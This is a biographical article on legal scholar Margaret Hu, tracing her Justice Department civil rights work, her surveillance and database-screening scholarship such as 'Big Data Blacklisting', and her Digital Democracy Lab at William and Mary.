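# Margaret Hu: from Justice Department civil rights lawyer to law professor at William and Mary

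## Education and nearly a decade at the Justice Department

Margaret Hu is an American legal scholar who works on civil rights, national security, surveillance and artificial intelligence (AI). She is the Davison Douglas Professor of Law at William and Mary Law School in Williamsburg, Virginia, where she directs the Digital Democracy Lab. Before she taught law, she spent most of a decade as a civil rights lawyer in the US Department of Justice, and she traces her later research on databases and AI to her work there after 11 September 2001.

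### Kansas, Duke and a clerkship

Hu studied at the University of Kansas, and most of the firm dates for her education come from its student newspaper. On 31 March 1993, McCormick and Stolle (1993) reported in *KU students win scholarships* that she had won a Truman Scholarship, which Congress established in 1975 for students heading into public service. About 80 of more than 900 applicants won one that year. Hu's was worth $3,000 for her last undergraduate year and $27,000 for graduate study. She was already heading the Kansas Governor's Student Advisory Council. She expected to graduate in 1994 and then take a break before law school to intern at a federal agency or study abroad.

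The newspaper gave her majors as women's studies, Chinese and political science. Later biographies mention fewer subjects. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society, where Hu was an affiliate scholar, lists a B.A. in East Asian Languages and Cultures, and William & Mary Law School's *Professor Margaret Hu to Join William & Mary Faculty* adds a US Department of Education scholarship in Mandarin Chinese. These accounts probably don't conflict, since Kansas seems to have taught Chinese in its East Asian department, but it isn't clear what happened to the other two majors.

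Lisondra's autumn 1993 profile, *SUA chief views her many feats with modesty*, reported that Hu hoped either to work as a public defender or to run a state's community service programme. Hu said she was more interested in policy than politics and wanted to reduce discrimination and inequality. A student's remarks to a student newspaper are weak evidence, but she made them eight years before the attacks of 2001, where most accounts of her career begin, including her own.

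After Kansas, she went to Duke Law School and then clerked for Judge Rosemary Barkett of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Clerks do legal research for a judge and help draft opinions, usually for a year or two. Her short biographies don't give dates for the law degree or the clerkship, but if she left Kansas on schedule in 1994, she did both in the seven years before she joined the Justice Department. Her William & Mary Law School faculty page, *Margaret Hu*, links to a full résumé, which may include the missing dates.

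### Joining the Civil Rights Division

The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division enforces federal laws against discrimination and divides the work by subject. The organisation chart in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Rights Division* (2010), from around the end of Hu's time there, shows separate sections for voting, housing, education, employment and disability, as well as criminal and appellate sections. A lawyer in one section might sue a county over its election rules while a lawyer in another sues a landlord who turns tenants away because of their race.

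Hu joined the Justice Department through the Attorney General's Honors Program, which recruits lawyers at the start of their careers, including those finishing judicial clerkships. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society says she joined through the programme "under Attorney General Janet Reno". But Reno left office in January 2001, at the end of the Clinton administration, and Hu's starting date is 10 September 2001, when John Ashcroft was Attorney General.

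A very similar biography, bepress' *About Margaret Hu*, mentions the Honors Program but not Reno. Neither page says when the Department selected her, as distinct from when she started work, so there is no way to tell whether the Reno line is an error. The September date has much better support. Hu has given it to a congressional committee and to an interviewer, and William & Mary Law School repeats it in *Professor Margaret Hu Joins the Washington Signal Lunch Hour Podcast*.

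Her second day in the job was the day of the September 11 attacks. In *Securing Americans' Genetic Information*, Hu (2024) told a House committee that she had started as a trial attorney and "immediately joined a post-9/11 Task Force" on homeland security and border security policy. (The statement's date, June 2024, must be a slip, because the text discusses a bankruptcy filing of March 2025.) In a 2026 interview with a Virginia business magazine (Hester, *Constitutional Law, Fundamental Rights, and Policymaking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*), she recalled giving policy guidance on databases and data analytics programs that supported immigration enforcement and homeland security.

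Hu doesn't name the task force or any of the data systems in either account, and she doesn't say what she advised. Although she started with a courtroom title, she describes almost only policy work and mentions no case she litigated.

It is easier to see why a government would want a civil rights lawyer involved with such systems. When an agency checks travellers or job applicants against its records, mistakes in those records may affect some groups more than others. A database may match a name transliterated from Arabic or Chinese less reliably than "Smith", and it may not promptly show that an immigrant has become a citizen. A rule that treats everyone alike on its face can then have unequal effects, which lawyers call disparate impact. This explains the general problem but isn't evidence of what Hu told anyone in 2001 or 2002.

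### The Office of Special Counsel and the White House

The best documented of her government jobs is a later one, in the Division's Office of Special Counsel for Immigration-Related Unfair Employment Practices, which was renamed the Immigrant and Employee Rights Section in 2017. According to a U.S. Department of Justice newsletter for the office's twentieth anniversary, it dates from 1986, when Congress added an anti-discrimination provision to the Immigration and Nationality Act and set up an office to enforce it. The same reform made employers responsible for checking that new workers were allowed to work in the United States. The provision addressed the risk that employers, to be safe, would avoid hiring anyone who looked or sounded foreign.

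The law is codified at 8 U.S.C. 1324b. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it bars employers from discriminating by national origin or citizenship status when hiring, firing, or recruiting for a fee. It also prohibits retaliation and unfair demands for documents during the Form I-9 process, in which new workers prove they are eligible to work. The firm compares the office to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination in general.

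A warehouse with fifty staff would break the law if it advertised for "U.S. citizens only" and turned away a refugee who had permission to work. In training slides, the U.S. Department of Justice (2012) gave a citizens-only hiring policy as an example of illegal discrimination and explained that the rule covers employers with more than three workers. There is an exception where another law or a government contract requires citizenship. Another set of slides from the U.S. Department of Justice lists the people protected from citizenship discrimination: US citizens and nationals, recent permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. Citizens are on the list because employers can also discriminate against them, and the same slides include a preference for H-1B visas, temporary visas for skilled foreign workers, among the examples.

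Hu was the office's special policy counsel. Her biographies don't date the post, but old staff directories provide some evidence. An archived copy of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Office of Special Counsel, Civil Rights Division* from November 2008 lists her under that title. The page has two update dates, January 2005 and July 2008, so she may have held the job for years by then, but only the 2008 date is reliable. The department still listed her when it updated the directory on 28 April 2009, three months into the Obama administration. The position of Special Counsel, the head of the office, was vacant at the time.

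Databases had become a large part of the office's business. The autumn 2008 issue of its newsletter, the U.S. Department of Justice's *OSC Update*, covered E-Verify, the online system through which employers compare a new worker's details with government records. It also carried guidance on "no-match" letters, in which the Social Security Administration tells an employer that a worker's name and number don't agree with its files. A mismatch can mean that the worker is using a false number, but it can also come from a typing error or a change of surname after marriage, so an employer who fires people on receipt of the letter will sometimes fire a citizen. The newsletter also printed a sample of a hotline call about E-Verify, since the office's work included settling such disputes by telephone before anyone filed a formal complaint.

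By March 2010 the office planned to use E-Verify data for its own enforcement. Seyfarth's *E-Verify Ups the Ante, Shares Employee and Employer Information with OSC* (2010) describes an agreement for US Citizenship and Immigration Services, part of the Department of Homeland Security, to share information from employers' queries, including workers' citizenship status, so that the office could look for misuse. A critical report on E-Verify's error rate and on misuse by employers had just come out. E-Verify's records could threaten civil rights by causing workers to lose jobs, but the government could also use them to find employers who abused the system. It is unclear whether Hu was involved in the agreement or still worked at the office that spring.

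The agreement does show that the office dealt with Homeland Security, which is relevant to the other gap in the record. In the Hester interview, Hu traced her AI research to her work in both the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. But none of her standard biographies lists a Homeland Security job, including the Stanford and bepress pages, William and Mary's 2022 announcement and its current faculty page. Hu gave no title or year in the interview. Homeland Security opened in 2003, so any work inside it came after her first year in government. The published material doesn't explain the discrepancy further, and contact between the two offices is not evidence that she was ever on Homeland Security's staff.

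Hu's remaining government post was senior policy adviser to the White House Initiative on Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, which works to improve those communities' access to federal programmes, according to the Stanford Center and a 2022 university profile, William & Mary's *Margaret Hu*. The dates are again missing, and the Initiative's history doesn't narrow them much, since the Clinton administration established it in 1999 and later presidents each revised it, as Business Insider's *White House AAPI Liaison Erika Moritsugu on Biden's new initiative* recounts. William & Mary's 2022 announcement lists the White House and the Office of Special Counsel as assignments Hu received during her tenure in the Division, so the White House post seems to have been part of her Justice Department career. The announcement also credits her with six outstanding performance awards in the Division.

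Hu hasn't said exactly when she left the department. She told Hester that she served for almost a decade, and in *The Philosophy of AI* (Hu, 2023) she told a Senate committee that she spent the first decade of her legal career there. Counting from September 2001, she would have left in about 2010 or 2011 by either account.

### How Hu connects the service to her research

In her House testimony, Hu said that her policy work after the attacks introduced her to the topics that now form the basis of her research on data privacy, cybersecurity and AI governance (the laws and institutional practices that control how AI is built and used). She gave a similar history in 2026 on *Preventing Constitutional Competition*, an episode of Fordham University's podcast Bite-Sized Business Law. The episode notes describe her path from the Civil Rights Division to AI law.

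This account comes from Hu herself or from institutions paraphrasing her, and people tend to make their careers sound more orderly in hindsight. It counts in the account's favour that it predates the current excitement about AI. A James Madison University profile from the years when Hu taught at Washington and Lee describes how, in Washington after the attacks, she watched the development of the bureaucracy and technology that a nation focused on surveillance would need. That summary doesn't mention AI. Later accounts emphasize it, but the concern with government data systems is present throughout.

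The other is the 2008 newsletter, which wasn't written with Hu's later career in mind. It shows that her office was dealing with E-Verify and mismatched records at about the time the directories list her there. That doesn't prove that she handled those questions herself, but a policy counsel there would almost certainly have known about them.

If her account overstates anything, it is probably how much began in September 2001. She was already interested in discrimination at Kansas. Her years in government seem to have focused that interest on databases that sort people, and she soon wrote about them. The list of publications on her faculty page begins in 2012, within a couple of years of her leaving the Division, and by 2013 it includes an article on biometric identification and surveillance.

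## Washington and Lee and Penn State: the articles on surveillance

By May 2013 Hu was back at Duke Law School, this time as a visiting assistant professor. *Fan on Hu’s Biometric ID Cybersurveillance* (2013), a post on the law professors' blog The Faculty Lounge, reported that she would join Washington and Lee University in Lexington, Virginia, that autumn. She taught constitutional, administrative, privacy and federal civil rights law there, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. William & Mary Law School says she received tenure in 2017, and also lists undated visiting professorships at Washington University's law school and Duke's Kenan Institute for Ethics.

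In 2020 she moved to Penn State as a professor of law and of international affairs, where she taught cybercrime, election security and technology policy. She was also associate dean for non-JD programmes (degrees other than the standard American law degree). She stayed until William and Mary hired her in 2022.

The articles that Hu's biographies mention most often predate her time at Penn State. In them, she argues that when the government checks people against databases instead of watching them in person, the usual legal protections for constitutional rights mostly don't cover it.

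### Identity cards and military databases

In *Biometric ID Cybersurveillance* (2013), Hu wrote about plans to add biometric data, such as fingerprints and iris scans, to everyday identity documents. US passports and driver's licences in some states already contained radio chips, and Congress had considered a "high-tech" Social Security card. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks, had wanted biometric passports linked to good data systems, and many policymakers thought fingerprints were harder to fake than paper cards.

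Hu was more concerned with what such a card could become. Governments have used identity papers to track ordinary people for more than 200 years, and they do it routinely, at a licence office or a border post. A paper passport reveals little between inspections, but a card with a radio chip and a fingerprint, tied to location tracking and a national database, could show where people are and what is in their records. Cybersurveillance, Hu's usual word for monitoring people through digital data and databases, would then be part of daily life.

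The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and courts applying it usually ask whether the government intruded where someone had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". That test suits a police search of a house, but Hu argues that it doesn't seem to stop an agency from collecting everyone's biometric data without suspecting anyone. She presented the article as the start of a project on the legal consequences, and made her proposals to the courts in later work.

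Mary Fan, a law professor at the University of Washington, reviewed the article warmly for Jotwell, the Journal of Things We Like (Lots). She recalled a border agent who could spot a fake passport partly from the pattern of its number, a skill that seemed old-fashioned beside the "dystopian world" Hu envisioned. Jotwell publishes reviews of work that its reviewers like, so hers doesn't show how sceptics received the article.

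Four years later, Hu (2017) wrote about the armed forces in *Biometric Cyberintelligence and the Posse Comitatus Act*. What the military calls "biometric-enabled intelligence" depends on databases of fingerprints, iris scans, face photographs and DNA. Hu preferred the term "biometric cyberintelligence" because the tool relies on cybersurveillance and on combining very large data sets. She worried about its move from foreign operations to domestic use.

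The Posse Comitatus Act, passed in 1878, generally forbids using the army to enforce domestic law. If soldiers collect fingerprints overseas for a database that an American police department later searches for a suspect, the Act may not apply, because it was written with troops in mind and no soldier has patrolled a street or arrested anyone. Hu concludes that neither statutes nor the Constitution yet cover the harm. She wants both the Act and Fourth Amendment privacy law strengthened against "militarized cyberpolicing", her term for mixing military and foreign intelligence tools with domestic policing.

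One objection to Hu's argument is that keeping agencies' records apart carries risk. After 2001 the government deliberately linked them, and a 2003 presidential directive led it to merge as many as twelve terrorist watchlists into one. Hu's argument is stronger as a warning about missing rules than as a case against sharing records at all.

### A worker whom E-Verify fails to confirm

Hu made her most detailed case in *Big Data Blacklisting*, which the Florida Law Review published in March 2016 in a volume dated 2015. The title refers to programmes that make people "guilty until proven innocent" because of a suspicious search result. Her examples are the No Fly List, the Terrorist Watchlist, E-Verify, the use of immigration and Social Security records to check voter rolls, and Secure Communities, which checked arrested people's fingerprints against federal databases to find deportable immigrants.

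Some of these programmes have no list of names. E-Verify, for example, only checks for records that don't match, but critics on both the left and the libertarian right call it the "No Work List" because people can lose their jobs over a mismatch.

In Hu's 2015 description of E-Verify, an employer enters a new worker's name, date of birth and Social Security number, and the system compares them with Social Security and Homeland Security records. It usually returns an answer in seconds. If the records don't agree, the employer receives a "tentative nonconfirmation" and must let the worker contest it. One of Hu's examples is Jessica St. Pierre, a US citizen in Florida who worked for a telecommunications company.

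The worker then has eight federal working days to contact the right agency. Officials have two more days to check the case by hand, though they can extend that deadline. If the mismatch remains, the system issues a "final nonconfirmation" and the employer may dismiss the worker. The worker had no formal appeal at that point.

St. Pierre couldn't clear up her mismatch and lost her job. She was out of work for three months and then took a job that paid much less. With help from the National Immigration Law Center, she later learned that the apparent cause was two spaces her employer had typed after her surname. Hu takes this account from an American Civil Liberties Union paper against E-Verify and treats it as an allegation. She also cites a former Navy captain with 34 years of service who needed a lawyer and two months to correct an error.

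Stories like these can't show how common the errors were. The best official figures Hu gives are from a 2009 evaluation by Westat, a research company working for Homeland Security. It estimated the share of authorized workers who received a mismatch in error and later had it corrected:

| Group | Erroneous mismatches, 2009 evaluation |
|---|---|
| US-born citizens | 0.1% |
| Permanent residents | 1% |
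| Foreign-born citizens | 3.2% |
| Other authorized workers | 5.3% |

At those rates, a million checks on US-born citizens would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and a million on foreign-born citizens about 32,000. The true numbers were higher by an unknown amount, because the figures leave out people who gave up or never heard about the mismatch.

Two of Hu's other numbers are less reliable. She writes that the error rate was 98 times higher for naturalized citizens than for the US-born, but that figure comes from a 2007 report, and by the 2009 rates it was about 32 times higher. She also says that employers may have denied work to "up to 189,000" citizens and other authorized workers. The figure in the government report she cites includes everyone whose case ended unresolved in fiscal year 2009, even people who had no right to work, so the true number is probably much lower.

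Hu's objection to the procedure doesn't depend on those totals. Workers can't contest a mismatch they don't know about, and the law relies on employers to tell them. In the 2009 evaluation, 98% of employers said they always told workers, but only 58% of the affected workers remembered being told, and only 28% of their files contained a signed copy of the notice. Some workers may have forgotten a conversation, but the missing notices are harder to explain. Some employers also broke the rules by secretly running applicants through the system before hiring them, so a rejected applicant might never learn why.

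Workers who do hear about the problem have to prove their own status. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, estimated in 2006 that 13 million citizens had no ready access to a passport, birth certificate or naturalization papers. Hu also points out that 85% of tentative mismatches went uncontested, but this is weaker evidence because many of those workers may have been unauthorized and had no grounds to contest them.

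The government addressed some of these problems. The share of checks ending in a tentative mismatch fell from 8% in 2004–07 to about 2.6% by 2010. Homeland Security set up a unit to monitor employers in 2009, and in 2011 it opened a website where people could check their own records before applying for work. It later began emailing workers directly about mismatches. The emails were probably the most useful change because workers no longer had to rely on their employer to tell them, though the employer still had to enter the worker's email address.

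### Why Hu wants more than a better appeal

Courts can review such a case under two kinds of due process. Procedural due process requires the government to give people notice and a fair chance to be heard before it takes away their liberty or property. Substantive due process requires the government to have a good enough reason for taking it away. A better appeal for St. Pierre would satisfy the procedural rule. Hu thinks courts should also ask whether a database should be able to keep a citizen from a job at all.

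Hu starts with the limits of the Fourth Amendment, which mainly restrains searches and investigations and so offers little protection against routine administrative checks. Procedural rights help more, but they don't address whether the screening itself is justified. They are also hard to use when people don't know that a database has flagged them, or when the evidence is secret. She argues that courts should consider the programmes together, because judging them one at a time hides how many ordinary freedoms now depend on the result of a database search.

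Hu proposes that courts recognize freedom from "big data blacklisting" as a fundamental liberty. The government would then have to meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, by showing that its reliance on big data was necessary for a compelling purpose and went no further than that purpose required. For the No Fly List, she alternatively suggests a process run by people, in which travellers could question witnesses and challenge the evidence.

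The proposal has little support in existing law, as Hu acknowledges when she calls this use of due process "speculative but perhaps necessary". She relies on three Supreme Court cases about personal information, including *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), which concerned a New York database of prescriptions for dangerous drugs. The government won all three. In the most recent, *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Court assumed that a right to informational privacy might exist without deciding that it did. Her argument has become harder to make since she wrote, because in *Dobbs* (2022), which ended the federal right to abortion, the Court insisted that rights the Constitution doesn't mention must be deeply rooted in history.

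Treating the programmes together causes problems, because E-Verify and the No Fly List have different purposes and produce different errors, and a judge applying strict scrutiny would want to know about each. The evidence is also uneven. For Secure Communities, Hu cites an estimate that immigration officers had apprehended about 3,600 US citizens by April 2011. The researchers extrapolated that figure from six cases in a sample of 375 people (1.6%). The agency's own records, which show immigration detainers against 834 citizens between fiscal years 2008 and 2012, are better evidence that the problem was real.

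Hu writes that the No Fly List had about 550,000 names in 2012, but a CBS News headline in her footnotes gives 21,000. The larger figure is probably for the wider watchlist.

The government's case for screening is strongest for the No Fly List, even though its procedures were weakest there. The Congressional Research Service's *The No Fly List* (2014) describes the old system, in which travellers could ask Homeland Security to review their case, but the government would never confirm or deny that they were on the list, and they had no chance to contest it. A court of appeals might then examine the government's evidence in private, without the traveller.

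After a federal court found this inadequate, the government published new procedures in March 2015. Travellers could now learn that they were on the list and might receive a summary of the reasons, though it could be incomplete. The government refused to allow live hearings or cross-examination, arguing in court that the reasons for most listings involved classified information. A terrorism suspect could learn a great deal from knowing who had informed on him.

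Courts usually weigh that kind of interest against the traveller's. The Congressional Research Service notes that several have found that a listing may impair the right to travel abroad, and use a balancing test to decide what procedures the government owes. One procedural claim forced the government to rewrite its rules, which counts somewhat against Hu's view that such claims are inadequate. But the new rules still kept much of the evidence from the people it concerned.

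Other scholars have tried to fix the procedures while keeping the lists. In *Making the No Fly List Fly*, Florence accepts that watchlists make sense for security and proposes notice and a fair hearing for everyone they keep from travelling or working. This proposal is more practical than Hu's because a court could adopt it without inventing a new right. Hu's is more useful if the screening would be unjustified even with an excellent appeal. A teacher of administrative law praised Hu's article on Jotwell, planned to use excerpts in class and called the result of such lists "Kafkaesque".

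E-Verify, the No Fly List and the voter checks were all still in use in 2025. That year Homeland Security expanded SAVE, the immigration-status system that some states use to check their voter rolls, so that election officials could submit names in bulk and search by Social Security number. The expansion makes out-of-date citizenship records a more pressing problem for voters. The E-Verify error rates Hu cites are from 2007 to 2010, so they are a poor guide to its accuracy in 2026.

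### "Equal but separate"

E-Verify puts every new worker through the same check, yet in 2009 it was much more likely to fail a foreign-born citizen than a US-born one. Hu (2017) built a general theory around that pattern in *Algorithmic Jim Crow*. Jim Crow is the common name for the laws that segregated Black and white Americans, mainly in the South, until the 1960s. States defended these laws as "separate but equal", claiming to treat each group equally after dividing people by race.

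Hu reverses the phrase "separate but equal." In an "equal but separate" system, the government screens everyone the same way, which looks fair. Unequal treatment comes later, through how officials design the system, interpret its results and act on them.

Suppose a border agency fingerprints and photographs every traveller and reads everyone's social media. Its software treats frequent trips to certain countries, or several spellings of one name, as signs of risk. Even if no rule mentions religion or ethnicity, a family that visits grandparents in Pakistan every summer will face more questions than one that goes to Florida.

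Hu expects this kind of disparate impact to fall mostly along familiar lines, such as race, national origin, gender and religion. But the system officially sorts people by "threat risk" or unusual data. Equal protection law doesn't treat those as protected categories, so courts may uphold the screening. Hu concludes that equality law will have to evolve to address it.

Selmi (2022) largely rejects legal scholars' worries about algorithms. He argues that algorithms are likely to discriminate less than human decision-makers, that many aren't the "black boxes" critics describe, and that existing disparate impact law can handle even those that are. It is fair to demand a comparison with people, because a border officer working from instinct may be far more biased than a database, and Hu's theory doesn't show otherwise.

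Selmi's confidence in the law is more convincing for employers than for border agencies. Disparate impact claims rest mainly on statutes covering areas such as jobs and housing. Someone challenging federal vetting usually has to rely on the Constitution, and Hu's prediction is strongest in those cases because courts generally require proof that the government meant to discriminate.

The Supreme Court soon decided a related case, *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which it upheld restrictions on entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. In *Digital Internment* (2020), Hu argued that the Court had failed to fully address the "Extreme Vetting" programme behind the restrictions. She compared the programme with the wartime treatment of Japanese Americans, which the Court had upheld in the 1940s. The decision in *Trump v. Hawaii* fits her expectation that security measures with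 unequal effects can survive review, but it wasn't a clean test of screening that looks equal at the start, because the restrictions named countries openly.

The title *Algorithmic Jim Crow* also claims more than the argument needs. Southern legislatures segregated people on purpose, whereas out-of-date records can produce "equal but separate" results without anyone intending them. Such results may be a reason to change the law, but they are a different wrong from deliberate segregation.

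### One book published, another missing

While at Penn State, Hu also edited *Pandemic Surveillance*, a volume on privacy, security and ethics that Edward Elgar published in 2022. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society listed her own book, *The Big Data Constitution: Constitutional Reform in the Cybersurveillance State*, as under contract with Cambridge University Press for publication in 2018–19. William & Mary Law School still called it forthcoming in 2022.

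*The Big Data Constitution* doesn't seem to have been published. Hu's faculty page at William & Mary Law School, dated July 2026, lists *Pandemic Surveillance* and a 2025 textbook but not this book. The page is incomplete, since it omits a 2025 article listed in the law school's online repository. But the repository doesn't list the book either, and a university would be unlikely to overlook one from Cambridge. Neither page gives a reason for the delay or indicates whether Hu still plans to publish the book.

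## William and Mary since 2022: the Digital Democracy Lab and present roles

Hu joined William and Mary as a tenured professor in the 2022–23 academic year. She had first earned tenure at Washington and Lee, and law schools often grant it on arrival to professors who already earned it elsewhere. The law school announced her appointment subject to approval by the Board of Visitors, the university's governing board. The board must have approved it, because she has been on the faculty ever since.

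The dean, A. Benjamin Spencer, gave two reasons for hiring Hu: she would add to the school's teaching on cybersecurity and national security law, and she could work with the university's growing data science programme. He also called her research on technology and democracy "cutting-edge".

Hu planned to set up a research lab on data and democracy to study how to protect data, both for public security and stable democratic government and for individual autonomy, dignity and freedom of expression. These aims can conflict. A state that checks its voter roll against more federal records may find more ineligible voters, but it may also mistake more citizens for noncitizens. Hu had already written about such errors in *Big Data Blacklisting*.

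### Two named professorships and five courses

Hu has held two professorships at William and Mary that are named after former deans of the law school. Named professorships are an honour and often come with extra money for research or salary.

In 2022 a William & Mary event page listed her simply as Professor of Law. By November 2023, when she testified to a Senate committee, she was the Taylor Reveley Research Professor. She still had that title on The Conversation, a news site for articles by academics, in July 2024 and on her William & Mary Law School faculty page in March 2025. By June 2025 she was the Davison M. Douglas Professor of Law. The change probably came that spring, but it could have been earlier if the law school was slow to update its page.

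She seems to have given up the first title when she took the second. Her 2026 biographies don't mention the first one, and that year the law school described another professor, Allison Orr Larsen, as a Taylor Reveley Research Professor. Larsen also holds a named chair, so the Reveley title appears to be a research award that professors can hold alongside another post.

Hu's William & Mary Law School page lists five teaching interests: Constitutional Law I, national security, privacy law, and seminars on cybercrime and election security. The list was the same in March 2025, but it doesn't show which courses she taught in a particular term. None has AI in its title, although Hu wrote a casebook called *AI Law and Policy*. The subject could come up in any of them.

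### The aims of the Digital Democracy Lab

The 2022 event page calls Hu the director of the lab, so it existed at least in name by then. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, calls her the lab's founding director. The earliest events in the lab's news list are from August 2023.

A law school lab is usually a research programme with a director, some students and a calendar of events. In William & Mary Law School's *Digital Democracy Lab*, the statement of purpose repeats Hu's 2022 plan almost word for word and adds seven research topics:

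- AI governance based on rights
- government oversight of data and AI systems
- the ethics of AI and data
- companies' own rules for data, security and AI
- misuse of data, including algorithmic discrimination and disparate impact
- digital methods of keeping people from voting
- the effect of data breaches and manipulation on democracy

Much of this continues her earlier work on disparate impact and voter rolls. Companies' internal rules are more of a departure, since her best-known articles are about what governments do with data. But she had also written about business, including in a 2020 article on Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

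The law school describes the lab's research as "translational", meaning that the lab writes legal and policy proposals for lawmakers, regulators and companies to adopt. The school's pages on the lab don't name any bill or company policy that came from this work.

### Events since 2023

The lab made its clearest attempts to reach policymakers in its first full year. On 18 August 2023 it held a workshop on AI governance called "AI & Democracy: Futureproofing 2076", a reference to the 300th anniversary of American independence. According to William & Mary Law School, the workshop's partners were the university's data science programme, Democracy Initiative and Global Research Institute, which works on international affairs.

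The lab also helped to coordinate "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: One Year Later", an event hosted by William and Mary, Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington. The Blueprint, which the White House published in October 2022, called for safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of dealing with a human.

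The last two would have helped Jessica St. Pierre, the worker in Hu's E-Verify example. But the Blueprint was only guidance, so a worker couldn't have enforced it. Any effect depended on agencies and companies choosing to follow it, which made a review after one year worthwhile. The lab's news list doesn't include any findings from the discussion.

Most of the other events were talks and lunch panels on campus. In September 2023 one panel discussed the recent indictments of Donald Trump and the January 6 report on the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In November another covered election security, AI weapons and information warfare. Early in 2024 Paul Burgess discussed his book *AI and the Rule of Law*, and Taylor Treece was due to speak on European Union laws about online competition and safety. Jocelyn Aqua spoke about Cambridge Analytica and the targeting of voters at an event the lab ran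 with the Data Privacy & Cybersecurity Legal Center.

Several autumn talks in the list have no year, but they come between entries for February 2024 and January 2026. Jules Polonetsky, who runs the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, was due to explain the basics of AI and machine learning. Rachel Chung's talk was about teaching people how AI works. Hu spoke with Trenton Ford and Sunita Patel on AI threats to elections, which suggests 2024, a presidential election year. The lab also co-hosted two talks with Russ Travers, a former acting director of the National Counterterrorism Center. The center keeps the government's main database of suspected international terrorists, and the watchlists Hu has criticized draw on it.

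On 29 January 2026 William and Mary hosted the AI + Democracy Conference 2026. The published details cover only an hour-long lunchtime panel, "The NEXT 250: Navigating the AI Revolution and the Future of Democracy", in Room 119, where the lab had held its January 6 panel. The conference may have included more. The notice lists the university as host but doesn't describe the lab's role.

These lunchtime talks are useful for law students, who could hear from a counterterrorism official and a privacy advocate at their own school. They are weaker evidence of research and are unlikely to lead to changes in statutes.

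### Output, staff and money

The lab itself seems to have published little. Its main page and news list include no reports, data sets or draft laws. Besides the talks, the news list mostly covers Hu's own appearances, such as her Senate testimony, podcast interviews and comments on a privacy case. In July 2026 she was an expert witness on police use of AI before the Illinois advisory committee to the US Commission on Civil Rights.

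Hu has published steadily since the lab began, including two law review articles in 2024 and the casebook in 2025. The law school lists these as her work and doesn't credit the lab. Her work and the lab's may be hard to separate in practice, because a small academic lab often consists of a professor's own projects and the students who help with them. If students worked on the casebook, for example, some of the lab's effort went into a book that carries only Hu's name. But counting the same publications as evidence of both a productive professor and a productive lab would be misleading.

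Students seem to do much of the lab's work. More than 25 supported it in the spring and summer, probably in 2026, judging by the entry's place in the news list. They worked on AI governance and on how new technology affects democratic institutions. The lab has no named employee except its director. It isn't clear whether the students received pay or course credit, or how many hours they worked, so their number alone doesn't show how much they contributed.

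The law school doesn't name a funder or give a budget for the lab either, though it does publicize other grants. In 2026 it announced that its Election Law Program had won a national research grant from the MIT Election Data + Science Lab to study how states register voters and maintain their lists. The grant went to James Alcorn and Rebecca Green, and Green had written a 2019 book chapter on digital election administration with Hu. The topic is close to the lab's interest in digital barriers to voting. The school would probably have announced a similar grant to the lab, so the lab may well run on Hu's time, student help and ordinary university money. This is only an inference, and a private gift could easily go unannounced.

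### Affiliations in December 2026

Hu's biographies list several affiliations outside the law school. Such affiliations usually give a professor access to seminars and collaborators rather than a second job. Organisations often leave old profiles online, so the date of the evidence matters in judging whether an affiliation is current.

| Organisation | Hu's role | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|
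| Global Research Institute, William and Mary | Affiliate | September 2026 |
| Data science at William and Mary | Affiliate | September 2026 |
| Institute for Computational and Data Sciences, Penn State | Research affiliate | September 2026 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Advisory board member | July 2024 |
| Center for Internet and Society, Stanford | Affiliate scholar | 2022 |
| Institute for Network and Security Research, Penn State | Affiliate faculty member | 2022 |
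| Asian Pacific American Bar Association of D.C. | Member and former vice president | 2022 |

The first three are safe to treat as current, since they appear on her July 2026 faculty page and in the biography in William & Mary Law School's online repository two months later. A 2026 speaker biography from the National Fair Housing Alliance lists the data science affiliation as the School of Computing, Data Sciences & Physics, which is probably the same affiliation under the name of the university's new school. Hu also still has a connection with Penn State's data institute, four years after leaving that university.

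It is unclear whether Hu is still on the Future of Privacy Forum's advisory board. She was a member when William and Mary hired her, and The Conversation still described her as one in 2024. Her 2026 biographies don't mention the board, but they are short, so the omission doesn't prove she has left. Polonetsky's talk at the lab shows only that the two organisations were in contact.

The evidence that Hu is still affiliated with Stanford is weaker. Her profile at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society still lists her at Washington and Lee, which she left in 2020. William and Mary's 2022 announcement is the last dated mention of the Stanford affiliation, which may have lapsed since. According to the Stanford profile, which gives no dates, she has also served as vice chair of the Kansas Commission for National and Community Service and on the board of the Harry S. Truman Library and Museum.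 The Kansas post fits the interest in community service she had as a student.

### The American Bar Association

Hu's best-documented outside role since moving to William and Mary is with the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest voluntary organisation of American lawyers. By November 2025 the ABA's president had appointed her to the advisory committee of its Standing Committee on Law and National Security, according to William & Mary Law School. The Standing Committee began in 1962 as the Committee on Education about Communism, and its work has since widened to intelligence, terrorism, technology and privacy.

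The Standing Committee holds a conference each autumn for government officials, practising lawyers, judges and academics. William and Mary co-sponsored the 2025 conference, held in Washington on 13–14 November, on whether the law could keep up with new technology. On the second day Hu moderated the panel "The AI Arms Race and National Security Law". Six students from her school went with her.

Three of the four panellists had held national security posts in Washington. Aaron Cooper, a partner at the law firm Jenner & Block, had been a deputy legal adviser for the National Security Council, and Will Hudson, a lawyer at the AI company Anthropic, had directed international cyber policy at the National Security Council. Josh Hodges had advised House Speaker Mike Johnson. The fourth panellist, Kat Duffy, works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations. None of them represented a civil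 rights group, so Hu's background may have been useful, though as moderator she would mainly have asked questions. The law school's account doesn't describe the discussion.

It is less certain that Hu still has the advisory seat, because American Bar Association (ABA) presidents serve for one year and her 2026 biographies don't mention the appointment. The ABA scheduled the next conference, on the law of AI, quantum computing and biotechnology in national security, for 8–9 October 2026, but the event notice doesn't mention Hu.

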